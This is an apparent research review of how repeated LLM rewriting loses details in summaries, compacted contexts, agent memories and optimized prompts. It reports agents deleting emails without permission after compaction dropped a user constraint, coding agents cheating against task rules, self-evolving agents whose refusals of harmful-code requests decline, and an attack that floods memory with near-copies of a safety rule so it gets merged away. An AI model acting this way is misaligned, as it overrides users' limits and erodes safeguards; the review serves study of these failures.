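In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries and marked 26 details to track, such as names, dates, percentages and quotations. They then had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass the story along a chain of 100 steps. Each step started a fresh conversation in which the model saw only the previous version and an instruction to share the "important parts" with the next agent. Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 of the 26 details survived.

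If every detail had the same small chance of disappearing at each step, about 21 would have remained after 20 steps. Instead, most of the loss happened in those 20 steps, and the count then settled near nine. The people, places and organizations in the story tended to last, while vote counts, percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt soon vanished. A line that has survived several rewrites is therefore probably safer than a new one, at least while the same model does the rewriting. The instruction invited the model to leave things out, so a rewriter told to keep everything should lose less.

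In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times, with instructions to preserve all the original meaning. In one chain that went through Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs became one about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock. Chains through French lost much less. At the lowest randomness setting, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Mohamed and colleagues used small models and note that their texts may not capture the rare information typical of specialized fields.

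Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested larger models on real documents from 52 fields. In each task, a model made an edit and then reversed it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them back into one. Perfect editing would reproduce the original document. After ten such round trips, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content, and the average over all 19 models was 50 percent.

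Of the 19 models, 17 handled Python code with almost no loss. They did worse on ordinary prose and on unusual formats such as music notation. This fits the idea that models preserve familiar material best, but comparisons between fields are rough because each field had its own scoring method.

Here too the damage slowed with time. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 percent after one round trip. At a constant rate of loss it would have ended at about 56 percent, but it ended at 71.5. Short tests still predicted long-run results poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 percent after one round trip but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

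Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, so the models could have changed one part of a document without touching the rest. They mostly wrote out whole files anyway, and their final scores averaged 6 points lower than without tools. A model that can make itemized updates may therefore still rewrite the whole file.

### Instructions that do not survive a summary

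Agents routinely rewrite long conversations as summaries, a process called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied how this affects side constraints, which are user instructions about how to carry out a task. In their first experiment, an agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterward it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Even when the instruction was repeated after compaction, the agent deleted emails without permission in 13 sessions.

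They then built a larger test suite, ConPACT. It inserts one of 15 constraints into a conversation history of about 100,000 tokens, has a compactor shorten the history, and checks whether the result still states the constraint. The histories come from ordinary chat, tool use and online research. On average, compactors kept 17 percent of the constraints. Methods that simply cut text kept almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7 to 98 percent depending on the conditions. A second test used 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software projects, and no compactor kept more than 28.6 percent of them.

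Constraints were more likely to survive when the history was shorter, when they appeared near the end of a conversation, or when the user had marked them as important. Constraints on how to reach an answer were the most likely to disappear. An explicit request to preserve all constraints helped, but fewer than 40 percent survived in the chat histories.

Wang and colleagues got much better results by storing constraints separately from the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraints into a list, which the software attaches to the summary. With this list, 90 to 95 percent of constraints survived. When agents had to choose between two actions, one of which violated a constraint, they chose correctly 93 to 96 percent of the time, up from about 54 percent, which is close to guessing.

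Since the summarizer never rewrites the list, repeated compaction should not degrade it, though the experiments covered only one compaction. The list can still miss specialized content because the small model reads only what the user wrote. A workaround that the agent discovered, like the UTC fix for month-end exports, would not be on it.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed agents through many compactions in a row. The agents had to rebuild a program from its behavior under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, and no step restored a missing rule. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models, since some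 compacted far more often than others. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

Task scores would not have revealed these omissions, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they compacted often or rarely. The agents could reread their own files to find out what they had built, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Losing the rules did not explain why some agents cheated, because they started cheating before the first compaction.

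Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that 81 percent survived the next compaction. That share is far higher than in ConPACT, probably because the models differed and because many of these instructions described the product itself. Summaries omitted 6 percent of requirements for features, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. The month-end workaround's ban on editing the expected dates is in the last group.

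An instruction such as "don't act until I tell you to" applies to every later action, so rare use doesn't explain its loss. The user mentioned it once, and the model could continue the task without it. These experiments therefore show that summaries leave out content that seems peripheral to the current task. A rule for month-end exports would seem peripheral on most days, but neither study varied how often an instruction was needed.

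### Notes written from earlier notes

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) studied knowledge that agents had to work out for themselves. The experiment used 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that the lamps show how to set the dials and that pressing the first button starts a countdown. Each attempt, called a life, earns up to five marks. An agent told nothing nearly always fails, while one given a 300-character statement of the rules nearly always succeeds, so the necessary knowledge fits in a short note.

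Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received a note of at most 300 characters from its predecessor, played, and wrote a new note for its successor. The new note replaced the old one however well or badly the agent had played. All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. The eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four lives for four of the models, and after 2.5 and three lives for the other two.

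Two more versions of the chain showed the cause. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in lives five to eight on the ten games where its chain fell furthest behind.

| Arrangement | What the next player receives | What the writer of the note can read | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 300-character note | Previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Chain with access to records | 300-character note | Previous note and records of all lives so far | 3.47 |
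| Records passed on in full | Records of all earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| Single agent | Its own full history | No note | 4.24 |

The last two rows show that changing the agent made no difference. The 300-character limit accounted for 0.82 marks of the loss, and writing each note from the previous note and a single life accounted for the other 1.82 marks, or 70 percent. This second cause accounted for 82 percent of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, each on its own ten worst games. Over all 56 games, access to the records recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost.

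Liu tried asking the writer to revise the inherited note, to record the evidence, and to keep a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open ideas, but these instructions hardly helped. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the score in the ordinary chain from 1.65 to 3.83, apparently because the longer notes had room for observations not yet explained.

Liu also graded the notes fact by fact. If one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did so 89 percent of the time. If a fact was missing, the next note supplied it 14 percent of the time. At these rates, notes should eventually contain about 56 percent of the facts (r/(r + d), where r is the 14 percent return rate and d is the 11 percent loss rate). The observed share leveled off at 50 percent. Some of the apparent losses are probably grading errors, since two grading models disagreed on 9 percent of judgments.

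The agents in the chains did forget facts, but the larger problem was that they seldom found the missing ones. One life often provided too little evidence to work out a rule, and the note did not pass on the evidence from earlier lives. An agent maintaining billing software could have the same problem if it sees one failed export in March and another in April, but its March notes leave out the first. The games are artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses in real work would be as large.

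### Toward the typical, and sometimes toward longer text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured the direction of drift more formally. Six models rephrased, continued or took inspiration from 20 human texts, over chains of 50 steps. For each property of the text, such as its length, the researchers fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

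final = I + s × initial.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads toward a fixed value, I/(1 − s), called an attractor. For example, if I is 300 characters and s is 0.4, a text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after one chain and 580 after a second, and approaches 500 with further chains. A text of 100 characters grows toward the same length. The strength of the attractor is 1 − s, which is 0.6 in this example.

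Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. They counted even a slight tendency for extreme texts to become less extreme, so the strength of the attraction is more informative than its presence. Attraction was weakest when the models had to rephrase without changing the meaning, and strongest when they were free to continue the text. A request to "improve" an instruction file probably falls between the two. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that some texts settled into short cycles during 50 rounds of rephrasing, while others kept drifting.

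The length that texts drift toward depends on the model and the instruction. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4o mini. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) asked four models to revise their own answers eleven times, giving them only the previous answer and a request such as "improve it". Under vague requests, code by Claude Sonnet 4 grew more than 40-fold and code by GPT-OSS-20B grew 34-fold. The share of correct programs was highest at the first turn for the stronger models and often close to zero by the fourth. The models no longer saw the original problem, so they probably lost track of requirements that the code did not spell out.

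Growth in a file therefore doesn't prove that its content is safe, but it isn't always a bad sign either. When Javaji and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for more detail on each step of a mathematical solution, it finished with 82 percent of its answers correct. Its starting accuracy across all the instructions was 7 percent. A model can work out a lost mathematical step again, which it can't do with a company's billing quirk. The playbooks that agents maintain can also shrink suddenly, which is called context collapse.

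The bias toward typical content is more consistent than the bias in length, but it combines two tendencies. Models return to familiar forms, as in the program mutations, and keep what seems central to the task, as in the news story and the summaries. Both tendencies work against an odd rule for a rare case. None of these experiments compared two equally odd rules, one needed daily and the other monthly, so they cannot separate the effects of rarity and oddness.

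They also cannot show what would happen if a score decided which versions to keep. Such a gate could reject a damaging rewrite before the next one builds on it, which would stop the kind of accumulation Laban and colleagues measured. But it can choose only among the versions the rewriter proposes. If nine in ten proposals omit the month-end workaround, a batch of five has only a 41 percent chance of including at least one that keeps it, and the gate must then score that version as better. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection might push a model away from the forms it tends to produce, but they did not test this.

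## Agents that accept every rewrite of their memory or playbook

Most agents that keep a memory get some feedback, such as an error message or a failed test, to guide each rewrite. But many have no check that can reject a rewrite, so the new version takes effect whatever it contains.

This kind of feedback should protect common content better than rare content, because it concerns only the task the agent has just finished. If an agent rewrites its file after every task, it can notice the loss of a rule needed in every task after one rewrite and put the rule back. The month-end workaround goes through about a hundred rewrites between uses. If it has a 98 percent chance of surviving each one, the chance that it is still there when the export next fails is only 13 percent. If it has been deleted, the agent can tell from the error that something is wrong, but not what the deleted line said.

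### Sudden and gradual shrinkage

The best-known case of loss in such a system comes from Zhang and colleagues, who developed an itemized playbook called Agentic Context Engineering (ACE). They tested an older system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates simulated apps such as email, payments and music. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a memory of strategies and code snippets, and in the version they used, a model rewrites the entire memory at each step. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent scored by an agent without any memory.

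The paper calls this context collapse. Lost content can explain why accuracy fell back toward 63.7 percent, but not why it fell below that. A memory of 122 tokens hardly burdens a model, so either the remaining text misled the agent or the last few points of the drop are noise.

The collapse is also only one step in one case study. Zhang and colleagues regard it as a general risk of wholesale rewriting. But in their main comparison, Dynamic Cheatsheet still did slightly better than no memory on AppWorld's normal tasks (65.5 against 63.7 percent) and much better on the harder ones (52.3 against 41.5 percent), so either such collapses are uncommon or the memory recovers from them.

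Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, recorded another collapse and published the memory's text. (The two papers have different first authors, both named Zhang.) Their agents did household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each stage, a small model, GPT-5-nano, read six more recorded attempts at one type of chore and then rewrote the memory. At stage 168 the memory contained 50 items and about 48,500 characters. Separate items explained, for instance, how cooling an object differs from heating it and when to carry two objects at once.

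At stage 169 it contained one item of 1,960 characters, a ten-step procedure with "a single, repeatable loop" for every type of chore. Half a sentence in step 2 covered heating, cooling and cleaning. The whole method for examining an object under a lamp became step 9. The table shows how many of 48 test chores three models completed.

| Model doing the chores | No memory | 50 items | One procedure |
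|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15 | 36 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19 | 37 | 24 |

The rewrite removed 96 percent of the text, but the smallest model kept 14 of the 20 extra successes it had gained from the memory. The largest kept only 5 of 18, perhaps because it had made more use of the details. The results are not broken down by type of chore, so it is unclear whether the lamp tasks suffered more than the others. One stage later, the memory had two items and was growing again.

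A prompt can also shrink gradually. *AnalogAgent* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the prompt of an agent that was trying to design a comparator, a circuit that shows which of two voltages is higher. The prompt shrank from 4,100 tokens at the first attempt to 2,400 at the tenth and 1,400 at the thirtieth. At first it contained the circuit simulator's account of the failure, including the point in the circuit where the equations had no unique solution and each method the simulator had tried without success. By the tenth attempt, general rules about transistor voltages had replaced much of this, and by the thirtieth, little remained except a Python error message.

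The change at the tenth attempt is more worrying for specialized content, because the simulator's account was particular to this circuit, while the voltage rules are in any electronics textbook and a model could produce them unprompted. The last change may have a more benign explanation, since a program that stops with a Python error may never reach the simulator, leaving no new account to keep. Bao and colleagues present only this one task, to motivate their own system.

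*Agentic Context Engineering* also uses the term "brevity bias" for the general tendency of optimized prompts to drift toward short, generic text. It cites earlier research on prompts for writing software tests, in which optimizers repeatedly produced instructions a model hardly needs, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

### How much itemized updates help

ACE divides the job into three roles, and the main experiments use the same model for all three. The Generator attempts the task and notes which playbook entries helped or misled it. The Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, which it may review several times. The Curator turns those lessons into new playbook entries.

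Zhang and colleagues ran ACE on AppWorld with and without the itemized updates. The agent completed 63.7 percent of normal tasks with no playbook, 67.3 percent with a playbook that the model rewrote in full, and 76.2 percent with an itemized one. Itemized updates accounted for 8.9 of the 12.5 points gained. When the agent had to complete every task in a scenario to succeed, the three scores were 42.9, 46.4 and 64.3 percent.

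The other parts of the design mattered less. The full system averaged 59.4 percent across both measures and both difficulty levels. Going through the training tasks only once reduced this to 56.8, and removing the Reflector as well reduced it to 55.1. An agent without a playbook scored 42.4.

This is fairly good evidence that wholesale rewriting reduces what an agent gains from its experience. But ACE comes from the same paper that named the problem it is meant to solve, and the comparison gives one score for each arrangement without showing which entries went missing.

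ACE can still lose entries. When the playbook passes a length limit, ACE merges and prunes old or low-utility entries. If utility means the number of times the agent has marked an entry helpful, rules that rarely apply are more likely to be lost. After 1,000 tasks, "Run the test suite before every commit" might have 1,000 marks and the month-end workaround ten, even if the workaround solved the problem every time.

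Zhang and colleagues found that the limit made almost no difference on FiNER, in which a model labels figures in financial documents with one of 139 types. Accuracy was 78.6 percent with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 78.3 percent with 100,000. They infer that pruning removes mainly stale or harmful text. That may be right, but if the 139 types were equally common, each would make up 0.7 percent of the test, and losing everything in the playbook about one of them would barely change the average. Changing how readily the system merged similar entries also had no consistent effect.

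Itemized updates do not make up for poor feedback. When ACE updated its playbook during the FiNER test without access to the correct labels, accuracy was 67.3 percent, compared with 70.7 percent for a model without a playbook. Presumably, ACE added wrong lessons as easily as right ones and, because it is designed to preserve entries, kept the wrong ones too.

A long playbook also uses more tokens. ACE more than doubled the text an agent read per task on AppWorld, from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. Most of this text was the same from one request to the next, so the provider could reuse earlier processing, which cut the bill for it by 83 percent. Long prompts may also distract models less than they used to. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues padded prompts with irrelevant puzzles, from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, GPT-5.5 lost 2.2 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.6. However, a model can ignore irrelevant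 puzzles, while it is supposed to follow all of the hundreds of instructions in a playbook.

They also tested ACE themselves, with mixed results. In ALFWorld, with GPT-5.4-mini and four repeats, the agent completed 52 percent of chores with no memory, 57 percent with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 75 percent with ACE. This fits the claim that itemized updates preserve more. But the agent completed 91 percent when it was shown summaries of past attempts with no lessons drawn from them. On AppWorld with the same model, ACE's accuracy at the end of a long run was 50 points below its best, the largest fall among the seven memory systems they tried.

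### More experience, worse memory

*Useful Memories* is the most thorough study of ungated updating so far. Its main experiments gave the rewriter correct solutions or successful attempts, to rule out the obvious explanation that a bad memory comes from learning from bad attempts. They then varied how the rewriter processed this material.

In ALFWorld, a memory that the model updated batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than one written in a single pass over the same attempts. Batches that mixed several types of chore damaged the memory faster than batches of one type. Giving the model each type separately also worked better when it wrote the memory in a single pass.

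This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on a new task gets worse at old ones. Mixing old and new tasks is a standard treatment for catastrophic forgetting, but here mixing did harm, apparently because the rewriter merged lessons that belonged to different tasks.

One experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test in which a model must infer from examples how one grid of colored squares turns into another. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave it the same puzzles one at a time, with correct solutions, and let it update its memory after each. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19. With a memory written from all 19 at once, it solved 18.

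The fall from 19 to 10 overstates the damage because the researchers chose puzzles the model had solved once, and it might not have solved them all again. Over ten runs, the model averaged 56 percent with the updated memory and 70 percent with the one-pass memory, a gap of 14 points that is still substantial but much smaller than the original.

They also ran ten repeats on a wider set of 33 puzzles. The model had solved each one without memory in at least half of ten runs, which gives a better baseline.

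| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round, the average had fallen by only 3.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. But the model now failed 11 of the puzzles every time, so to reach that average it must have solved the other 22 about 83 percent of the time. The memory had made most of the puzzles easier but a third of them too hard for the model to solve, and a gate based only on the average might well have accepted it. Between the first round and the tenth, the model stopped solving only a few more puzzles entirely, but it became much less reliable on the rest.

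The way the researchers chose the puzzles guaranteed full coverage in the first row, but chance is very unlikely to explain the 11 failures. A puzzle that the model solves half the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going unsolved in all ten runs.

Stronger models did not clearly avoid the problem. In another experiment, four models ran inside OpenCode, a general coding agent, and could freely inspect, revise and delete their memory. The researchers tested each model on 50 puzzles as it gained experience.

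| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores rose and then fell, but picking the highest of several noisy scores as the peak (the winner's curse) would produce some of that pattern even if the memory hadn't changed. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem, and it shows that two models ended 10 points worse than with no memory, one ended the same and one ended 8 points better. With 50 puzzles, differences of that size could also be chance. The safest reading is that several hundred steps of experience had produced no dependable benefit, which is disappointing given that three of the four models had gained at least 12 points along the way.

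### Which part of the update does the damage

An update can harm a memory if the rewriter misses something when it first summarizes an attempt, spoils an old entry while editing it, or reads old mistakes and repeats them in new entries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried to separate these causes by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see or do when it updated its memory. The table gives accuracy after 400 puzzles, with an update after each one.

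| What the memory update allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Editing existing entries | 43.2% |
| Adding entries only, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting entries, without editing | 64.0% |
| Adding entries only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No lessons, just the solved puzzles themselves | 76.6% |

They conclude that editing entries in place is the most damaging step. The table supports this only in part, because forbidding edits gained 6.8 points and hiding the old entries gained another 20. When the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles instead of after each one, hiding the old entries no longer helped. Hiding them also led the model to keep writing the same lessons until the memory no longer fit in the prompt. Seeing the old entries evidently has benefits too, and whether they outweigh the harm depends on how often the model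 updates its memory.

A model that could delete memory entries scored 14 points higher than one that could only add them, and its memory was smaller. Most of what it deleted was therefore probably wrong or redundant, as the rival explanation of text loss would suggest. The result does not show that deleting rare rules is safe, because every type of puzzle in this test came up often.

In another test on the same puzzles, models could choose at each step to keep a solved puzzle unchanged, delete something, or combine several puzzles into a general lesson. They mostly kept solved puzzles unchanged. When the researchers hid the lessons, the models retained nearly all the benefit of memory. Hiding the saved puzzles instead lowered accuracy to about the level without memory.

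The abstract of *Useful Memories* reports that models that could choose whether to consolidate were twice as accurate as models that had to consolidate every time. In its ten-run comparison, the gap was smaller with an update after every puzzle, at 49.0 percent to 43.2, and the models that had to consolidate did better with batches of 8 or 32 puzzles. The last row of the table, also an average over ten runs, is stronger evidence for keeping original records.

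The researchers accept that agents can't store everything and will eventually have to summarize. With limited room, a model must choose which records to keep, and it can overlook some types of work for a long time. This test had six types of puzzle, and it took 568 examples for the retained set to include all six. An agent would probably take far longer to store a record of something that happens in one task out of a hundred.

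### Lost rules and distorted ones

A memory can get worse because it loses useful content or because the content that remains is wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe their findings as distortion rather than loss, and their clearest examples support that description.

In one run, GPT-5.4 updated its memory through 250 puzzles of six types. The final memory had two entries, both about puzzles in which the solver keeps the most common shape, and nothing about the other five types. The researchers gave the model a new puzzle whose rule was to keep the largest shape. It solved all ten test grids without the memory but only two with it, because it applied the rule about the most common shape. The remaining entries caused the harm, and losing the text would have done none by itself, since the model could work out the missing rule from the examples.

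Losing the billing workaround would be different, since the agent can't infer the fix from a failed export. Puzzles a model can solve from scratch are a poor test of what happens to knowledge it can't reproduce.

One sequence of edits does look like the loss of specialized content. The memory contained a strategy for puzzles in which a frame surrounds some of the shapes. The first version had steps for erasing the frame and everything outside it and, in some puzzles, for mirroring the remaining shapes, with a formula for the mirroring. A later version replaced the mirroring step with one for recoloring the shapes, and the last version replaced that with one for moving them. The instructions about the frame, which applied to all the puzzles, stayed nearly the same throughout. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but this is one example picked for illustration, and the rewriter could equally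 have dropped the special cases because they were older or because they were rare.

In another example, by contrast, the advice that took over was needed less often than the advice it displaced. In a 200-stage ALFWorld run, the memory held 42 varied items at stage 20 and 38 at stage 200, so counting the items would have shown little change. But by stage 200, 21 of the 38 began with almost the same advice, to light everything with the desk lamp, which is useful in only one of the six types of chore. The memory had also lost a tip for cooling and cleaning objects, which are two of the six. The largest of three models completed 41 of 48 chores with the original memory, 22 with the final one, and 19 with none.

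These failures also limit how much can be learned from a usage counter. ExpeL, another memory system in the study, gives a rule votes when the model endorses or edits it. After 200 stages of ALFWorld, the top rule had 99 votes. It had started as a specific instruction about examining one object with the help of another, but edits had turned it into advice to choose actions that advance the current goal. The rule kept its votes through these edits, so its total still included votes earned by the original instruction.

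None of these studies measured how the loss of an item depends on how often tasks need it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues deliberately used equal numbers of each type of chore, so their results concern the harm from repeated rewriting when no type is rare. They came closest when they built a memory from a single type of chore, picking something up and putting it elsewhere, and then introduced a second type in which the object must be cleaned first. The more rounds of the first type had gone into the memory, the more it interfered with the second. *Agentic Context Engineering* reports only averages, and *AnalogAgent*'s case study follows one circuit.

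### Refusals that fade during ordinary work

An agent may need to refuse harmful requests only very rarely. One that fixes software bugs all day gets no feedback on whether it would still refuse to write malware.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a standard set of real software bugs three times and write down strategies from its attempts. They then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 percent of these requests before working through the bugs and 54.4 percent afterward. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

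This is a large functional loss, but not a text loss. The model had learned to refuse in training, the experiment did not change its weights, and Shao and colleagues do not report that any written safety rule disappeared. The new strategies seem to have made the agent more likely to complete whatever it was asked to do. The experiment compared no strategies with the full set, so it cannot show whether particular strategies were responsible or whether any long list of coding advice would have had the same effect.

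They also looked at advice that works in common cases and fails in unusual ones. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a short history of the agent's past actions and how well people had rated them. In one, a medical agent with such a history reassured a person who had been shot and suggested breathing deeply. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good ratings before, even though this was bad for the user or the business. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the figure measures how models use a misleading memory, not how often agents build one.

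*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tracked how safety declined over time in agents that worked in a simulated household and stored experience only from harmless tasks. Every 20 steps, the researchers checked how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate rose sharply at the start and then leveled off, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further.

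The timing of the decline is a clue to its cause, as it was in Lenski's bacteria. If refusals depended on written rules that disappeared one rewrite at a time, they should decline slowly at first. A sharp early drop looks more like antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a change that helps with the current work damages something else. The later decline might have a different cause.

Written safety rules could also be lost. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a system which keeps memories according to task success can discard the ones that matter for safety, leaving later versions with no record that those safety constraints existed. It also describes an attack on systems that merge similar entries, in which the attacker adds many slightly different copies of a safety rule so that the clean-up step merges or removes the original. The argument is plausible and consistent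 with So and colleagues' experiments with deleted safeguards, but the paper does not measure how often either kind of loss happens.

In both experiments on refusals, the agent's ordinary work never required it to refuse. The experiments show what can happen to a function that is never used, but not whether occasional use would preserve it. An experimenter could test this by mixing harmful requests into the ordinary work, at one task in ten for some agents and one in a hundred for others, and comparing how well each group still refuses.

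## Prompt optimizers that keep only higher-scoring versions

An optimizer that keeps only higher-scoring versions would probably have rejected the rewrite that emptied Dynamic Cheatsheet's memory, because accuracy fell by almost ten points, but it could easily miss the loss of one rare rule. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) might do better here than most such optimizers because it does not select prompts only by their average scores during its search.

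### How GEPA searches

Agrawal and colleagues give GEPA's rewriter scores, traces, error messages and any other text the evaluator produces, such as a list of grading criteria that an answer failed. If a system has several prompts, for example one for writing search queries and one for writing answers, GEPA revises them in turn. Revisions that pass the small-batch test join the pool of candidates.

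The optimizer then needs a prompt to revise next. Always taking the one with the highest average tends to waste the budget on small variations of an early success. GEPA chooses differently:

1. For each validation task, it finds the highest score that any prompt in the pool has achieved, and lists the prompts that achieved it.
2. From the listed prompts, it removes any that another prompt dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.
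3. It picks one of the remaining prompts at random, favoring those that are among the best on many tasks.

The prompts that remain after step 2 are the Pareto frontier. On four benchmarks with a small Qwen model, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the highest-scoring prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and revising prompts from the top four raised it by 5.1.

A prompt stays on the frontier as long as it is the only one in the pool that solves some task, however badly it does on the others. Suppose the validation set has 100 tasks, one of them a month-end export that only one prompt solves. If that prompt is among the best on 60 tasks, and the four other prompts on the frontier are each among the best on 75, GEPA picks it as the next parent with probability 60/(60 + 4 × 75), or one in six, because selection is proportional to these counts. A child that drops the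 workaround may also join the pool, but its parent stays there.

Chance weakens this protection. In the earlier example, an agent without the workaround still gets 20 percent of month-end exports right. If the pool contains ten prompts without the workaround, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of them passes the test. The specialist prompt then no longer has the top score on that task to itself, and another prompt may dominate it. The specialist prompt also has a 30 percent chance of failing the test.

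GEPA protects a prompt that leads on only one task while the search is running, but at the end it returns the prompt with the highest average score. A prompt that leads on one task in a hundred and trails on the rest will not be returned, so its workaround reaches the user only if some descendant combines it with good general instructions. GEPA has an optional merge step that combines two lines of descent, but it takes each prompt whole from one line or the other, so it cannot bring together two rules from different versions of the same prompt. Merging raised the average score by about 1 point with GPT-4.1 mini and lowered it by about 2.5 points with the Qwen model.

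### What the finished prompts contain

Agrawal and colleagues include a prompt that GEPA generated for a system that answers questions by searching twice. The original prompt was one line asking for a search query based on the question and a summary of the first document. The optimized version is a page long and consists mostly of general advice, such as looking for what the first search missed and not paraphrasing the question. But it also includes an instruction that if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should be something like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

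That detail presumably came from a training task, and it survived to the end of the search although hardly any other question concerns Madeira. It may have lasted because it illustrates a strategy that helps with many questions, or just because it was in the same text as good advice. Either way, a gated optimizer can add very specific content and keep it. The original one-line prompt had no such content to lose, so the example is weaker evidence of whether GEPA preserves what a user has already written.

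*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) compares the length of GEPA's prompts with the length of prompts from two other optimizers. The first is a deliberately simple search in which a model reads a few random examples and writes a prompt from scratch, and the program keeps whichever prompt scores best on validation tasks. The second, MIPROv2, searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. The table gives prompt lengths in tokens, with GPT-4.1 mini.

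| Benchmark | Simple search | GEPA | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 227 | 1,330 | 748 |
| LiveBench-Math | 337 | 984 | 950 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 460 | 2,309 | 2,922 |
| HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | 591 | 2,105 | 2,521 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 259 | 1,254 | 1,893 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 270 | 1,180 | 1,978 |

All three methods select prompts by validation score, so the presence of a gate does not determine how long the prompts become. How the optimizer writes new prompts seems to matter more. GEPA's rewriter works from an existing prompt and a description of its failures, which encourages additions each time, whereas the simple search starts over. GEPA and the simple search both averaged 61.1 percent accuracy across the six benchmarks, though GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA and 4 points worse on PUPA. These results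 are mostly from single runs.

On PUPA, GEPA's prompt seems to have had the opposite of the problem with rare rules. The system has to remove private details from a request before sending it to an outside model. GEPA's prompt accumulated exceptions from particular training tasks, and Chen reports that these did not carry over to the held-out tasks. Chen suggests that this is why the simple search's single general rule did better. Nobody tested the prompt again without the exceptions, so we don't know how much of the 4-point gap they explain.

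These lengths are hard to reconcile with brevity bias as a general rule. That claim comes from research by Gao and others in 2025 that covered only the writing of software tests, though *Agentic Context Engineering* extends the criticism to GEPA. Agrawal and colleagues do emphasize that GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, but MIPROv2's prompts include long worked examples. GEPA's search prompt is much longer than the line it started from.

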